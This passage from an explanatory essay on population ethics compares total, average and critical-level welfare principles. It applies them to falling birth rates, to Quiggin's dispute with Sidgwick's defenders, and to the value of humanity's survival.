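| Mexico | 1.8% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| United States | 2.2% | 6.5% | 3.9% |
| China | 3.8% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| India | 2.6% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Japan | 3.2% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% |

With the higher level, Mexico falls behind Japan again, and most of India's growth disappears. India's consumption was below $3,800 for much of the period, so the critical-level principle counts many of its additional people as losses. Many readers will see this as a reason to reject such a high level, but the low zero also needs a defense. Adhami and colleagues infer it from what people would pay to avoid dying, and assume that someone would want as much compensation for a 1% chance of never having been born as for a 1% shorter life. This inference has the same problem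 as the surveys of the neutral point, because a person can have strong reasons to go on living that are not reasons to start a life.

They make no recommendations about birth rates, because their calculation leaves out how additional people affect pollution, new ideas and the skills of the workforce. Others already use similar figures to make decisions. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, based the model in its online calculator, *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), partly on their paper, and it uses a similar approach to estimate the value of policies that affect growth.

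### Falling birth rates

In 2025 the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso published *After the Spike*, a book arguing that the world should worry about having too few people. Morris quotes the book's three main claims in a review also titled *After the Spike*: people worldwide will most likely have too few children to replace themselves, so the population will shrink exponentially; a stable population would be better overall than a shrinking one; and nobody yet knows how to stabilize a shrinking population.

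The first and last claims are factual. Most people already live in countries with fewer than two children for every two adults. If each generation were four-fifths as large as the one before, the tenth generation from now would be about a tenth as large as today's. But *A book review from Inside Story* (2025) points out that a decline to zero follows from the assumption that birth rates will stay below replacement indefinitely, which nobody can observe in advance.

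The claim that a stable population would be better depends on both facts and values. According to Simon & Schuster's page for *After the Spike*, depopulation will neither solve climate change nor raise living standards, and progress may need more people than we are going to have. Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, finds a much smaller effect in the United States. Using simulations that change only the birth rate, he concludes that continued low fertility will probably lower living standards, but only slightly and after a long delay. He also finds that a return to replacement fertility would lower them for several decades.

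How much this finding matters depends on the principle. Suppose again that the smaller generation is 8 billion people at 7, but that the 10 billion are only 1% worse off, at 6.93. The average principle still favors the smaller generation. The total principle favors the larger by 69.3 billion to 56 billion, and so does the critical-level principle unless the critical level is above 6.65. When population size has little effect on living standards, the outcomes differ almost entirely in the number of lives, which gives someone who accepts the total principle a strong reason to care about birth rates and someone who accepts the average principle little reason. Spears and Geruso could therefore be right about every fact and still not persuade someone who gives no weight to the number of lives. If a larger population raises welfare by producing more ideas, all three principles favor it, so the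 choice between them doesn't affect the conclusion.

In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Karpf describes Spears and Geruso's book as a liberal case for pronatalism, the view that people should have more children. He warns that calls for more babies tend to turn into calls for "more of the right kind of babies". None of the three principles supports that step, because they all ignore who has which level of welfare. But his warning is a reason for caution about policy even if Spears and Geruso are right that more people would be better.

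### Quiggin's objection to counting possible people

Quiggin's dispute with the pronatalists is mainly about values. He argues that the early utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham to John Stuart Mill, wanted to limit population growth. One of them, Francis Place, took legal risks in the 1820s to spread information about contraception. In Quiggin's view, they counted the people who existed and the children who would be born, but not hypothetical extra people who might raise the total. He thinks utilitarianism went wrong when Sidgwick included these hypothetical people.

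Chris Bertram, a political philosopher, objected in the comments that we can't separate the children who will be born from hypothetical people, because with different policies or other choices, nearly all of those children might never be born. Quiggin answered with the example of a family deciding whether to have a child. He said the parents should ask whether the family would be happier with the child or without. They should give the child's happiness the same weight as everyone else's when they consider having the child, but when they consider the alternative, they need give no weight to someone who will never exist.

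This answer doesn't distinguish Quiggin's view from Sidgwick's, because a child who never exists adds nothing to the score on the total principle either. The issue is how to count the child's welfare if the child does exist. Suppose three people have a welfare of 7 each, and after the birth all four would have 6. If "happier" means a larger total, the family is happier with the child, by 24 to 21. If it means a higher average, the family is happier without the child. But then a child with a welfare of 6.9 would also make the family less happy, even without lowering the others' welfare, which few parents would believe. The parents could instead consider only the three existing people, but then they would not be giving the child equal weight.

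Sidgwick's defenders reply that Bentham and Mill never rejected his view of population, because they had not considered the question. It is hard to imagine Mill approving if humanity chose to die out so that the last generation could consume slightly more. Sidgwick's defenders add that leaving a question unanswered is no improvement when every possible answer has drawbacks.

Quiggin accepts that there may be no perfect answer. He compares Sidgwick's search for a complete and rigorous theory to similar projects in mathematics and voting theory, which ended in impossibility theorems. This is a good reason to distrust what a principle implies about unimaginably large populations, but a weaker reason to avoid comparing 8 billion people with 10 billion, since a government that can influence population size will affect it whether or not it has a theory.

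He also points out that applied economists nearly always study a fixed population or compare averages, so in practice they don't follow Sidgwick. Most measures of growth fit that description, but the leading climate models maximize total welfare. If a policy doesn't change population size, the choice between a total and an average doesn't affect who counts, but it does affect how much more we should spend on preventing warming if the future population is larger.

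### The value of humanity's survival

The largest effect a policy could have on population would be to prevent or cause human extinction. If humanity's survival would lead to a trillion future lives, each at a welfare of 6, those lives would add 6 trillion to the total. On the critical-level principle, they would add 4 trillion if the critical level is 2, but subtract half a trillion if it is 6.5, so extinction would be better. On both principles, whether humanity survives matters enormously when the future population would be very large, but the critical-level principle ranks survival above extinction only if future lives are above the critical level on average.

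On the average principle, humanity's survival is good only if it raises the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Whether survival is good can therefore depend on how well people lived in the distant past, including the ancient Egyptians. Suppose there are 100 billion past people, 8 billion present people with a welfare of 7, and a trillion future people with a welfare of 6. If the past people had an average welfare of 1, the future people raise the overall average from 1.44 to 5.56. If the past people also averaged 7, the future people lower it from 7 to about 6.1, so their existence counts as a loss.

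The size of the unaffected population also matters. Tarsney and Thomas compare preventing a catastrophe with improving the lives of people today. In their example, 10 billion people live now at a welfare of 1, and 100 quadrillion future people will live at 2 if humanity survives. They calculate how large a benefit the present people should give up to make that future possible. The next table divides their figures by the number of present people.

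| Unaffected beings, all at 0 | Largest benefit to give up, per person, on the average principle |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 10 trillion | About 2,000 |
| 100 quintillion | About 20 million |

Under the average principle, if there are no unaffected beings, present people should give up at most 1 unit each, almost regardless of the number of future people. A larger benefit would raise their own average above 2, the highest the future could achieve. With many unaffected beings at 0, a benefit to 10 billion people barely changes the overall average, while 100 quadrillion good lives can change it a great deal. In the last row, the average and total principles both give an answer of about 20 million. Nobody could receive a benefit that large, so in practice both principles would put survival first.

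The middle row may be the most realistic. Ten trillion is Tarsney and Thomas's cautious estimate of the number of past mammals, weighted by lifespan and neuron count and then rounded down. Under the average principle, survival is therefore very valuable if these animals count and future people will be better off than the animals were. Under this principle, the existence of future people is a very large loss if they will be worse off than the unaffected beings.

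The result also changes if we ask how much harm present people should accept, rather than how large a benefit they should give up. Suppose their welfare would be 1.5 if humanity ended with them. Even with no unaffected beings, the average principle would then require them to accept a loss of 5 million units each so that the future people could live at 2. Present people would make up only one ten-millionth of the resulting population, so their suffering would hardly affect the average. The average principle can therefore require sacrificing people today for a vast future, an objection critics usually raise against the total principle.

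Arrhenius and colleagues suggest that even here the principles might support similar policies. Economic growth, better technology and human development raise average welfare, and may also make wars and pandemics less likely. If they do more for survival than specialized projects such as deflecting asteroids, both the total and average principles support them. The two principles are more likely to differ on a project that reduces the risk of extinction but does nothing else for people alive now. The total principle can justify spending a great deal on it, while the average principle may justify very little unless unaffected beings are numerous and had much worse lives than our descendants will.
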